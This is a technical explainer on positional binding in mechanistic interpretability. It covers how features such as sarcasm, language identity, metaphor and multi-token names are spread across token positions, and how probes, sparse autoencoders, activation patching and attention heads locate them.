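# The problem of positional binding in interpreting transformers and convolutional residual networks

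## What does it mean to interpret a network one position at a time?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer passes numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained network computes by studying these activations and the weights that produce them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when knowing its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as finer control over it.

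Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and convolutional networks, long the standard choice for images, both divide their input into pieces and keep a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each piece. A position is a place in the input with its own vector, such as a token (a word or part of a word) in a text, a patch in an image, or a square on a board. Most interpretability tools take in one vector at a time. This is convenient, but a property found in one word's vector may belong to the surrounding phrase or the whole text, and a property missing from that vector may be in the next word's vector. Here, positional binding means tying a feature to the position or stretch of positions it belongs to.

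### The array of activations

The activations can be written as an array h[layer, position, channel], where a channel is a single entry in a vector. Without the last index, h[l, t] is the whole vector at layer l and position t. *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs, lists GPT-3's dimensions as 96 layers and 12,288 channels, so a ten-token sentence produces 122,880 numbers at each layer and nearly twelve million across all layers. Someone who examines h[40, 7] is looking at about a thousandth of them.

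Each position on a board or in an image needs two coordinates, so the array becomes h[layer, row, column, channel]. A network that keeps a chessboard at full size has 64 positions. In a photograph, each position usually covers more than one pixel. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches 16 pixels wide, which makes 196 positions, each with 768 channels in the base-sized model. Many convolutional networks also shrink the grid as they go deeper and add channels to compensate, so the coordinates of a position in a late layer refer to a larger block of the image.

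### What changes a vector, and where the change comes from

In a residual network each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes on the sum:

h[l+1, t] = h[l, t] + update[l, t]

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each position has its own stream, and what a layer writes there stays until a later layer removes it. Residual convolutional networks (ResNets) work the same way, except that they also apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself.

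In a transformer the update has two parts, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write in this order, leaving out the normalisation steps:

a[l, t] = attention(h[l, 1], …, h[l, t])

m[l, t] = MLP(h[l, t] + a[l, t])

update[l, t] = a[l, t] + m[l, t]

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. It takes in the vector at position t and returns an update for the same position, using the same weights at every position. Attention is the only part of a transformer language model that moves information between positions. Its components, the attention heads, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, with weights that depend on content.

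Elhage and colleagues analyse the simplest transformer without attention, which turns a token into a vector and the vector straight into a prediction. The best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding MLPs would not lift this limit, since each would still work from one token. Reading such a network one position at a time would be safe, because h[l, t] would depend only on token t and its place in the text. Attention removes that guarantee by letting h[l, t] depend on other tokens as well.

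Convolutional networks can be divided similarly. Tolstikhin and colleagues point out that a 1×1 convolution combines the channels at a single location, while a larger convolution also mixes locations. Their network uses entirely separate MLPs to mix channels and to mix locations. It represents an image as a table with a row for each patch and a column for each channel, and applies one MLP to each row and another to each column. It reached 87.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, after training on 300 million images.

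| Component | Vectors it takes in | Vector it changes |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in a transformer | the one at t | the one at t |
| 1×1 convolution | the one at (i, j) | the one at (i, j) |
| Attention head in a language model | those at t and all earlier positions | the one at t |
| 3×3 convolution | those at (i, j) and its eight neighbours | the one at (i, j) |

An MLP works inside one position, but *Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) notes that it can use information that attention has brought there from other positions. For example, once an attention head has copied "not" to the position of "bad" in the phrase "not bad", the MLP at "bad" can compute that the phrase is mild praise.

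Sorting the terms of the sum does not undo the mixing between positions. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a deeply linear structure, and h[l, t] does equal the original token vector plus every update since. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this helps researchers less than it seems to. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, the stream at a later layer does not simply equal its old value plus v, because the MLPs and normalisation steps in between respond nonlinearly and attention also draws on other positions. Removing the attention terms at t also fails to isolate what belongs to token t, because the MLPs computed their terms from a vector that already contained information from other positions.

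### Features and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a knight standing on a certain square. This is a working definition. Sharkey and colleagues report that the field has no satisfying formal one.

Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed vector v whose dot product with h[l, t] measures how strongly the feature is present. (A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a linear feature this way, at a stated layer and position. That position is where one takes the measurement, and the definition does not specify what the feature is about. Sharkey and colleagues find good evidence that networks represent some concepts as directions, but they also cite models that do not represent other concepts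 this way.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The simplest kind consists of a direction and a threshold, which a researcher fits to labelled examples. As an invented example, suppose vectors have only four channels and a probe for sarcasm has weights (0.5, 1, −2, 1) and a threshold of 1.5. In the remark "Oh great, another meeting", suppose the vector is (1, 2, 1, −0.5) at "great" and (2, −1, 0.5, 3) at "meeting". The score at "great" is 0.5 + 2 − 2 − 0.5 = 0, which is below the threshold. The score at "meeting" is 1 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 2, which is above it. This is the usual procedure, and here it labels the same remark as not sarcastic at one position and sarcastic at another.

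A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that finds candidate features without labelled data. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them, with a training penalty to keep that number small. Zhang and colleagues say the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as there are channels. People or language models then name each entry after the texts in which it is active. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues these entries, labels one from layer 7 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B "sarcasm".

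Activation patching tests whether activations matter to the output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces chosen activations with those from a run on another input, and sees whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. In the example, the network should connect the Space Needle with Seattle. The researcher adds noise to the tokens "Space Needle", which makes the probability of "Seattle" fall sharply, then restores the clean vector at one layer and one position and measures how much of the probability comes back.

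Patching also shows why working on single positions is so tempting. Each replacement needs its own run of the network. For ten tokens in a network of 96 layers, patching each vector separately takes 960 runs, while patching every pair would take 460,320.

### Two mistaken inferences

Reading positions singly invites two errors, one after a tool finds something and one after it finds nothing.

> "The vector at token t contains F, so F is a property of token t."

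Interpreting a network one position at a time assumes that the vector at position i, deep in the network, still represents the word that went in at position i. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) call this the token continuity assumption in *LLMs Explain't*. They were studying how language models handle abstraction, for example by looking at the attention between "Labradoodle" and "dog", and found that the assumption did not hold. By the middle layers, a token's vector pointed in a markedly different direction from the one it started with, and tracing the residual stream showed it turning into a mixture of several positions. The change of direction is weak evidence on its own, because an MLP processing only the original word could also cause it, so the tracing is the stronger evidence. Elhage and colleagues avoided calling these vectors "embeddings" because they believe that the residual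 stream at one token often has space set aside for information about other tokens.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) provides a cleaner example. The researchers gave a model a puzzle in which one list pairs colours with shapes, a second pairs shapes with items, and the question names a colour and asks for the item. They trained probes at every layer and token. In the text-only model, each shape in the second list picks up an index marking where the same shape stood in the first list, and the item next to it then copies that index. A probe at the item's token can therefore read off the position of a different token, the matching shape in the first list. Blocking attention between these tokens confirmed that the model relies on this route.

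The "sarcasm" entry in Llama raises the same question in a milder form. The SAE assigns it a separate strength at each token, but a high value at "meeting" would not mean that the word itself is sarcastic.

> "The vector at t lacks F, so the network does not represent F."

Sometimes the vector at t cannot contain F, whatever the network has learned. Attention in a language model carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) observe in *Mixing Mechanisms* that in "Tim loves tea", nothing can copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim". A probe at "Tim" therefore cannot read what Tim loves at any layer, though the model may well answer correctly when asked.

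In other cases no single position holds all the information. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports an experiment on a vision-language model, a transformer that takes in images as well as text. The researchers replaced the residual vector at every text token and every layer, one at a time, to trace information the model needed for its answer. Around layer 20 the information was at a token naming a shape. From layer 23 to layer 29 it was at a later colon, where patching had its largest effect, 78.6%, at layer 24. No single replacement at the tokens between these two changed the answer. The researchers conclude that the information is spread over several tokens as it moves from the first position to the second. Someone who patched only one of the tokens in between would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

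A negative result from an SAE is even weaker, because the dictionary may lack an entry for a feature that the vector contains. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

Both errors treat what may be several positions as one. An evidence position is one whose input helps determine whether the feature is present. A storage position holds the feature after the network has computed it. A reading position is where the network uses the feature or where a researcher probes for it. For Tim's taste in drinks, the evidence positions include "Tim" and "tea", and the storage position is probably "tea", but the unsuccessful probe reads at "Tim".

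### Positional binding and entity binding

The word "binding" is also used in this field for entity binding, the way a model links things that a text puts together. For example, after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", entity binding lets the model answer "Who loves pie?" with "Ann". In positional binding, the researcher rather than the model has to connect a feature to a position.

The entity-binding literature also uses the term "positional mechanism", which makes confusion more likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it for one way of retrieving a bound entity, in which the model locates pie in the second clause and then retrieves the person from that clause. They contrast it with a lexical mechanism, which retrieves an entity through its partner, and a reflexive one, which uses a direct pointer to the answer.

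The researchers used patching to separate the three mechanisms. The original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, the first two clauses pair Joe with ale and Ann with pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the vector at the last token of the second run and put it into the first. If the vector carries "second clause", the model should answer "jam"; if it carries "Ann", "ale"; and if it carries a pointer to "pie", "pie". In a longer test, with twenty groups of three entities each, the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest.

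So "positional" there refers to an index that the model itself uses, the number of a clause. The two subjects overlap in one respect, because the earlier studies that Gur-Arieh and colleagues review found that a language model binds a group of entities by gathering information about all of them at the last one. After "Ann loves pie", the vector at "pie" holds information about Ann, so a probe that detects her there reveals a fact about the clause.

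## Why do sarcasm, language and word pairs have no single position of their own?

A transformer has one vector per token, but the part of the input that makes a feature true may be one token, two words some distance apart, a sentence or a whole document. A span feature is a feature of a stretch of text or a region of a grid, rather than of a single token or square.

Pairs of tokens and stretches of text also outnumber vectors. A ten-token sentence has ten vectors at each layer but 45 pairs of tokens, and a page of a thousand tokens has 499,500 pairs. The architecture has no separate vector for the pair "wit" and "dry", or for the second sentence of a paragraph. If the network represents a fact about either, it must do so in the vectors of individual tokens, and training determines which ones.

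### How much of the input settles a feature

| Extent | Example | What settles it | Where a left-to-right model can first represent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | the word "irony" appears | that token | at the token |
| A pair of words | "dry" is a metaphor when it describes "wit" | both words | at the later word |
| A sentence or short passage | a remark is sarcastic | the wording and the situation | where the last necessary clue arrives |
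| A document | the text is in Spanish | most of its words, none of them essential | at the first telling word, with more certainty later |

Neuronpedia lists an SAE feature from layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with the label "words related to irony". A single token is enough to identify such a word but not to tell whether a text is ironic, and ironic texts seldom contain these words.

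Even a word pair is a span feature. "Dry" is literal in "dry skin" and metaphorical in "dry wit", so neither word is a metaphor on its own. Attention has to combine information from both words at the later one.

The rows overlap somewhat. Sarcasm, for example, may depend on a stock phrase such as "yeah, right" or on a message someone sent three days earlier.

### Evidence, storage and reading in one sentence

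Even for a simple metaphor, the positions that supply evidence, store the feature and use it can differ. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B four labelled examples followed by either "The skin is dry. This sentence is:" or "The wit is dry. This sentence is:", which the model had to complete with "literal" or "metaphoric". They then patched single vectors from one run into the other and measured how far the balance between the two answers moved.

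The largest effects were in three places. The first was the word that differed, "skin" or "wit", which is an evidence position. The second was the end of the sentence, at "dry" and the full stop after it. The full stop is the same in both sentences, so it provides no evidence, but it appears to be a storage position. The third was the colon at the end of the prompt, which is the reading position because the model computes its answer from the vector there.

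Li and colleagues found further support for this when they plotted the full-stop vectors along the two directions in which they varied most, and metaphorical sentences separated from literal ones. They also trained a method to find a small subspace at the full stop that controls the answer. On adjective phrases from eight subject areas, replacing 16 dimensions of the vector flipped about 79% of Llama's answers in the intended direction. Language models similarly store sentiment partly at commas.

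A probe at "wit" would miss all this because, when the model processes that word, the sentence could still continue literally, as in "The wit is asleep", where "wit" means a witty person. Patching "wit" changes the answer because later positions use the vector there, although that vector cannot yet contain the feature.

Patching also misses evidence that both prompts share. "Dry" is just as much evidence as "wit", but it appears in both prompts, so swapping the word itself would change nothing. In another test, the researchers compared "The breeze is cold" with "The breeze is ice", where the shared word is the noun "breeze". Which half of a pair looks like the evidence therefore depends on which half the researcher chose to vary.

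### "Lovely, the train is late again"

Sarcasm usually takes more than two words to establish, and the clues can come in any order. Suppose that each word and punctuation mark in this remark is one token:

| Token | What the text so far settles |
|---|---|
| Lovely | praise, which may or may not be sincere |
| , | nothing more |
| the train is | the subject is a train, which could still be early |
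| late | the praise clashes with bad news, so sarcasm is likely |
| again | the delay is a repeated one, which makes sarcasm likelier |
| . | the remark has ended without a reason to welcome the delay |

The full stop matters because the speaker might have continued, "Lovely, the train is late again, so I can still catch it," which is sincere. The vector computed at "late" does not change when later tokens are added, so only the vectors at those later tokens can reflect the added words.

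Now compare the sarcastic remark with "Lovely, the train is early today". The two are identical up to and including "is". In a language model h[l, t] depends only on tokens 1 to t, so the vectors at those first five tokens are the same, number for number, at every layer. No classifier can give them different scores. The best it can do at position t is to estimate

P(sarcastic | token 1, …, token t)

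If 30% of the remarks that begin with "Lovely" in a data set are sarcastic, the best estimate of the probability of sarcasm at that token is 0.3 for all of them.

This is a problem for the convenient method of training a probe by giving every token the label of its sentence. The remark about the late train then yields eight training examples marked "sarcastic", five of them from before the bad news. The remark about the early train yields the same five vectors marked "not sarcastic". At these positions a probe can learn only how often people who open this way are being sarcastic. A larger model or more data would not help, because the words that determine the label have not appeared yet.

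The same limit applies when the model generates the remark itself. If the prompt asked for sarcasm, the vector at "Lovely" can reflect that. Otherwise the vector can at most reflect how likely a sarcastic continuation is, because the model has not yet generated the words that would make the remark sarcastic.

In "The train was two hours late. Lovely," every clue comes before the praise word, so attention can carry "late" to the position of "Lovely." A probe there may succeed, although it was bound to fail when the praise came first. Testing only one order could easily lead to a general conclusion about praise words that holds only for that order.

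The restriction comes from reading left to right. In a model such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words, attention covers later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the vector at an opening "Lovely" can depend on "late" from the first attention layer onwards. Such a model could in principle learn to copy a sentence label to every token, though training may still leave the feature somewhere else. With a left-to-right model, a researcher can get some of the same benefit by feeding in the remark twice, because the model has already processed "late" by the time it reaches the second "Lovely".

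### Sarcasm inside trained models

That a vector could carry sarcasm does not show that it does. The closest test of a single word comes from robotics. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, drive a robot's face from a language model's activations, token by token, and wanted to know whether their readings follow the situation or merely the words. They built 200 matched triplets from a sarcasm-detection data set. Each version consists of one sentence of context and a quotation:

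- The sarcastic version has a bad situation and positive words.
- The sincere version has a good situation and exactly the same words.
- The literal version has the same bad situation as the sarcastic one, but with negative words.

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is, measured here on a scale from −1 to 1. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, valence at the main positive word was 0.22 lower on average in the sarcastic version than in the sincere one. In Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.16 lower. The word and the quotation around it were the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the context. The bad news comes before the positive word, as in "two hours late. Lovely.", so the vector at that word can reflect it.

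The test measures valence, though, and does not isolate a sarcasm feature. At the last token, the sarcastic and literal versions had similar valence readings, with 81.5% of pairs less than 0.15 apart, so the reading could not distinguish a sarcastic "lovely" from a literal "awful". Bad news might also lower valence at the next positive word even without sarcasm. A fourth version, with a bad situation and sincere praise for someone who helped, would have tested this.

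Some of the drop at "lovely" may instead reflect a prediction that the text will continue gloomily. Liu and colleagues built the valence scale by averaging the model's output vectors for 50 pleasant words and subtracting the average for 50 unpleasant ones. The model uses these output vectors to score candidates for the next token, so projecting a final-layer vector onto the difference measures, up to scaling, how much higher the model scores the pleasant words than the unpleasant ones, on average, as the next token.

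Steering experiments, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations and observe the output, test sarcasm more directly. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) define irony as a contrast between intended and literal meaning, and sarcasm as criticism or mockery, often expressed through irony. They took the vector at the final token of each sarcastic text, where the model has read all the clues, and averaged these vectors. From this they subtracted the average for plain image captions. They added the resulting direction while a model continued an ordinary caption, and another model judged the result.

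Across four models, the method significantly increased metaphor in 88% of the combinations of model and language, irony in 58% and sarcasm in 38%. The share of sarcastic continuations from Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.4% in English and rose from zero to 3.8% in Chinese. This is weak evidence that vectors at the final token hold something that can produce sarcasm. A caption about a man on a horse offers little to be sarcastic about, and sarcastic posts differ from captions in many ways besides sarcasm. When the researchers used literal examples from the same sources as the figurative ones, average gains across the four kinds of figurative language stayed positive in both models they tested.

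Probes have done better on rhetorical questions, which are closely related to sarcasm. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell questions like "Who would ever agree with this?" from real requests for information. On Twitter data, probes that used the last token's vector reached an AUROC (the chance that a rhetorical question gets a higher score than an ordinary one) of about 0.85 to 0.9. Averaging the vectors of all tokens gave no improvement and made the results less stable.

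The study also casts doubt on whether rhetorical questions share a single feature. Probes trained on Twitter posts worked on Reddit comments and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8. But when two such probes ranked the same texts, their lists of the most rhetorical questions often overlapped by less than 0.2, where 1 would mean identical lists. Some probes responded to a stance that runs through a long argument, and others to the local form of the question. So even within this one category, the relevant text can range from a few words to a paragraph.

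Sarcasm may well divide in the same way. The "sarcasm" entry for Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia has a second automatic label that includes "mock agreement and emphatic qualifiers", and the feature is active at 0.163% of tokens, or about one in 600. Both facts would fit a detector of stock phrases better than a feature that stays on throughout a sarcastic passage, but the site shows no activating texts that would settle it. Automatic labels alone are a poor guide. For one entry in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia gives a label about the marker "[sic]" from one labelling model and a label about sarcasm from another.

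### Language, where nearly every word is evidence

Sarcasm often depends on one or two clues. In a Spanish text, nearly every word is evidence of the language, so a reader could miss any one of them and still recognize the text as Spanish. Digits, punctuation, many names and words that languages share are exceptions. For example, a receipt that reads "Madrid, 14/3/2026: chocolate, 2 €" could be in Spanish, Portuguese or English.

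Texts can also mix languages. In "Vamos al meeting", the last word is English but the sentence is Spanish, so the language at that position depends on whether we consider the word alone or its surroundings.

The network also uses information about a text's language more often than information about sarcasm. A language model predicts the next token at every position, and nearly always has to favour one language to do so. It therefore reads the language at practically every position, so training encourages the network to make that information available even at a comma or a date.

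Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE entries that respond to one language. They ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and scored each entry s for each language L:

score(s, L) = (mean activation of s over the tokens of L) − (average of the same mean over the other nine languages)

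In most languages one entry scored far above the rest.

Entries that respond to different things can have the same high mean. An entry with strength 1 at every Spanish token has a mean of 1, but so does an entry that has strength 10 at one token in ten and is inactive at the rest, perhaps because it detects "de" and "que". The second entry would be a feature of common Spanish words, and it would not help us tell whether the model represents the language of the passage.

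A mixed-language test helps separate these possibilities. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write five sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalents in other languages. After a Spanish beginning, French and Korean nouns activated Gemma's Spanish entry more than they did alone, though still less than Spanish nouns did. The French entry became weaker at French nouns. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. A detector of common Spanish words would not activate at a Korean noun. The test is small, with only five sentences per language, but it suggests that the vector at the noun combines the noun's own language with that of the words before it.

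To find out whether the model uses these entries, the researchers removed them from the residual stream. For an entry with direction d, scaled to length 1, they replaced each vector x with

x′ = x − (d · x) d

which leaves nothing along d. Removing a language's top two entries made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected other languages far less. In some layers, removing two French entries together harmed French more than the two separate removals added up to. In six layers Spanish suffered too, because one of the "French" entries was also among the top two for Spanish. These losses are averages over whole texts, so they show that the entries matter without showing at which tokens.

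Looking at one language alone produces many false candidates. An entry for full stops or spaces is active in every Polish sentence, and only a comparison with other languages shows that it isn't specific to Polish. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, used random tokens in place of text in other languages. For each of 100 sentences, they drew a sequence of about the same length at random from the model's vocabulary. They kept the SAE entries that were active in all the sentences and discarded any that were also active in all the random sequences. This eliminated nearly all the candidates in Llama 3.1 8B and typically left fewer than five per language. For each language except English, the strongest remaining entry was active almost only in that language. Removing the top two entries at a given layer made predictions worse for the target language and barely affected the others.

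Unlike the other languages, English had few entries that survived the filter. Those entries were barely active, and removing them changed almost nothing in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts, so no small set of entries isolates it. The filter may also contribute, because Llama's vocabulary contains many English words and fragments. A random sequence will usually include some of them, so an entry that responds to English tokens would be active in the random sequences and the filter would remove it.

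*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used no random sequences and did find English entries, although in a smaller Llama model and in the output of its MLPs. To count as specific to a language, an entry had to be active at more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its texts, and no other language could reach half its rate. Of about two million entries, 540 met these criteria. Counting how many of the 540 are active over a whole text identified its language about as well as fastText, a standard text classifier. The automatic description of one English entry lists numbers, dates and punctuation among the tokens where it is active. If the description is right, the model can store the fact that a text is English even at tokens that are not evidence of English.

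The thresholds also show how little a single token may reveal. *LangFIR* counts an entry as active in a sentence if it is active at one or more tokens. Even under the stricter rule of Andrylie and colleagues, an entry can be zero at almost nine tokens in ten, and the usual SAE penalty on activity favours such zeros. A researcher who checks one token of a Spanish text and finds the Spanish entry at zero therefore learns very little about whether the model represents the text as Spanish.

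## How does attention move information between tokens?

The vector at "York" can represent the city of New York only if an attention head brings information about "New" to it. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position up to and including the current one, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights.

### The equations for one head

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn each vector in the residual stream into a shorter query, key and value:

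q[t] = W_Q h[l, t]

k[s] = W_K h[l, s]

v[s] = W_V h[l, s]

The query at position t and the key at position s give a score, and the scores give the weights:

score[t, s] = q[t] · k[s] / √d

A[t, s] = exp(score[t, s]) / (exp(score[t, 1]) + … + exp(score[t, t]))

Here d is the length of the query vector, often 64 or 128. The second line is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. The head then takes a weighted sum of the values, and the fourth matrix turns the result into a vector as long as the residual stream:

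out[t] = W_O (A[t, 1] v[1] + … + A[t, t] v[t])

The model adds out[t] to the stream at t. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) gives the same computation in matrix form. The outputs of all the heads in a layer add up.

Suppose a text begins "in New York" and a head's scores at "York" are 0 for "in", 4 for "New" and 0.6 for "York". The exponentials are 1, 54.6 and 1.8, so the weights are about 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. A gap of three or four points between scores is enough for a head to take nearly all its information from one token.

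The sum in the softmax stops at t, so later positions get no weight. At the first position the sum has only one term, so the weight is always 1. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) notes that the vector there is therefore a fixed function of the first token at every layer, whatever text follows.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

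W_Q and W_K affect only the attention weights, through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, and W_V and W_O affect only what the head copies, through the product W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues describe these as separable operations.

An attention head can use one kind of information to choose where to attend and copy another kind from there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, using a poem in which one line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam". At the second token of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key at the line break contains a feature for following an "ee" sound. The head therefore finds the line break by rhyme, but it copies information about the line break, not the rhyme, which makes a line break more likely as the next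 token.

Two heads can also take different information from the same vector, so one head may copy a feature from a position when another does not. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the W_O W_V matrices of 80 heads in Llama-2-7b that copy word meanings, and applied the sum to the vector at the last token of each word. In the resulting space, Athens − Greece + China was nearest to Beijing. Such arithmetic gave the right word about 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The matrices of 80 other heads, which copy exact tokens, worked better for spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

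A large attention weight is also poor evidence that a head has moved anything of interest. In many models, heads put most of their weight on the first token. Ruscio and colleagues found a head in the small model Qwen-2.5-3B that gave the first token 99% of its weight on average. A probe trained to identify which of four topics a text was about scored 22% on the vector at that token, no better than guessing, because that vector depends only on the first token. In Mistral-7B, the positions where the topic probe did best, at about 40%, received average weights below 1%. Some researchers therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector when they map attention, so that a large weight on a very short value vector adds little to the map.

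### One move per layer

Attention in layer l takes as input h[l, s], the vector that enters the layer at position s. Anything the model computes at s during layer l first appears in h[l+1, s], so attention can move it to later positions only from layer l+1 onward. Attention can never move it to earlier positions.

An attention head can move information between two tokens in a single layer, whether they are adjacent or a thousand tokens apart. But if the model must combine that information with something else at an intermediate token before moving it on, each further move needs another layer. No attention follows the MLP in the last layer, so a fact that this MLP computes can influence later positions only through the token the model outputs, which becomes part of the input.

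Luger and colleagues traced a case in which attention moved information twice. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote Zambian features at "a". A head in a later layer, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", responded to those features and put a weight of 0.87 on "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, which fits their other evidence that the later head links places that do not belong together. The tokens alone do not explain the link between "Ivory" and "a", because the word "a" has nothing to do with Africa. Someone who found a Zambian feature at "a" and took it for a property of that word would be making the first of the two mistaken inferences.

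The timetable gives the earliest layer in which information can move, but the information may be gone before a later head can read it. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, tested how well features last at a single position in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They fitted a linear map from the vector at one layer to the vector at the same token some layers later, and checked how well it predicted each SAE feature. When the map started one or four layers before layer 10, it predicted many of the features at layer 10 almost perfectly. It predicted fewer over seven or ten layers, and did worse at layer 20 than at layer 10. A prediction can fail because the model deleted the feature on the way, because a later layer computed it afresh, or because attention brought it from another token, which the map did not use.

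### "New York" at the position of "York"

The simplest span feature is a two-word name. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how a single position can come to represent such a name. At layer 0, the vector at "York" encodes only the token itself and, in some models, its place in the text. If y is the strength of the feature "the current token is York", then y = 1 here.

A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one. At "York" it gives "New" a weight of 0.95, as in the example above. Its W_O matrix writes what it copies into a separate subspace, a set of directions that the model does not use for the current token. The strength of "the previous token is New" is then x = 0.95. The separate subspace preserves word order. If the head wrote "New" along the same directions as a current token, the vector at the end of "New York" would look much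 like the one at the end of "York New". The stream has room for this subspace because it has many more dimensions than one head uses.

A linear score that adds the two parts gives nearly 2 for the pair and about 1 for either half. A unit in the MLP can then subtract 1 and apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

| Text | Position | x | y | x + y | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
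| New York | York | 0.95 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| New Jersey | Jersey | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| old York | York | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| old Jersey | Jersey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a separate feature that no linear score could have produced. If a score c + ax + by is zero in the last three rows, then c is zero from the row for "old Jersey", a is zero from "New Jersey", and b is zero from "old York", so the score for "New York" is also zero. The MLP can compute the feature because the ReLU is nonlinear. It can write the result along a new direction, and a head in any later layer can then copy "New York" elsewhere without copying everything that "New" and "York" have in common with other names.

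However, a probe that thresholds x + y at 1.5 already picks out "New York" before the MLP runs, so a successful probe does not show that the model has formed the feature in the last column.

The unit can still activate slightly when "New" and "York" are not adjacent. In "from New Haven to York", some of the head's remaining 0.05 weight could fall on "New", giving the unit a value of up to 0.05. Subtracting 1.1 instead of 1 would prevent this and still give the real pair a value of 0.85.

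The model can represent the pair "New York" at "York" but not at "New", where it can only predict what follows, as at the opening "Lovely". Sometimes the prediction is good. After "The mayor of New", a model may already give "York" a high probability. Llama-2-7b splits "Eiffel" into three tokens, and the first pieces are probably enough to identify the tower before the word "Tower" appears.

### How trained models find the previous token

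Real heads are less tidy than this one. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 without running the model on any text. GPT-2 adds a token vector e and a position vector p to make the input, so the score between two positions splits into parts. With M = W_Qᵀ W_K, and leaving out scaling and bias terms, it is

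(e_t + p_t) · M (e_s + p_s) = e_t · M e_s + p_t · M p_s + e_t · M p_s + p_t · M e_s

The first term depends only on the two tokens. In one head, the earlier tokens with the highest scores for "Jackson" were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In another, the top token for "tarian" was "Liber". The second term depends only on the two positions, and the researchers found that it favours nearby tokens. These heads combine a preference for close tokens with a preference for tokens that often go with the current one. If the current token is "York", such a head would respond more strongly to "New" just before it than to "old".

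A word can span several tokens, so the previous token is often not the previous word. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda reports a few hours of experiments on whether GPT-2 Small tracks word position as well as token position. Each prompt had a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens. A probe on the last token of each word, after layer 3, could often identify the word's position among the seven, even when words in different positions ended at the same token position. The probe was much less accurate on later words, and Nanda notes that it may partly have relied on token position or on whether a token starts with a space. If GPT-2 Small does track word position, attention heads could use it to attend to the previous word or the third item in a list.

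A head that looks like a previous-token head in one test may also do other things. Luger and colleagues found an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The same head links the two tokens of years like 1776 and attends from one line break to an earlier one.

### How trained models combine the pieces of a word

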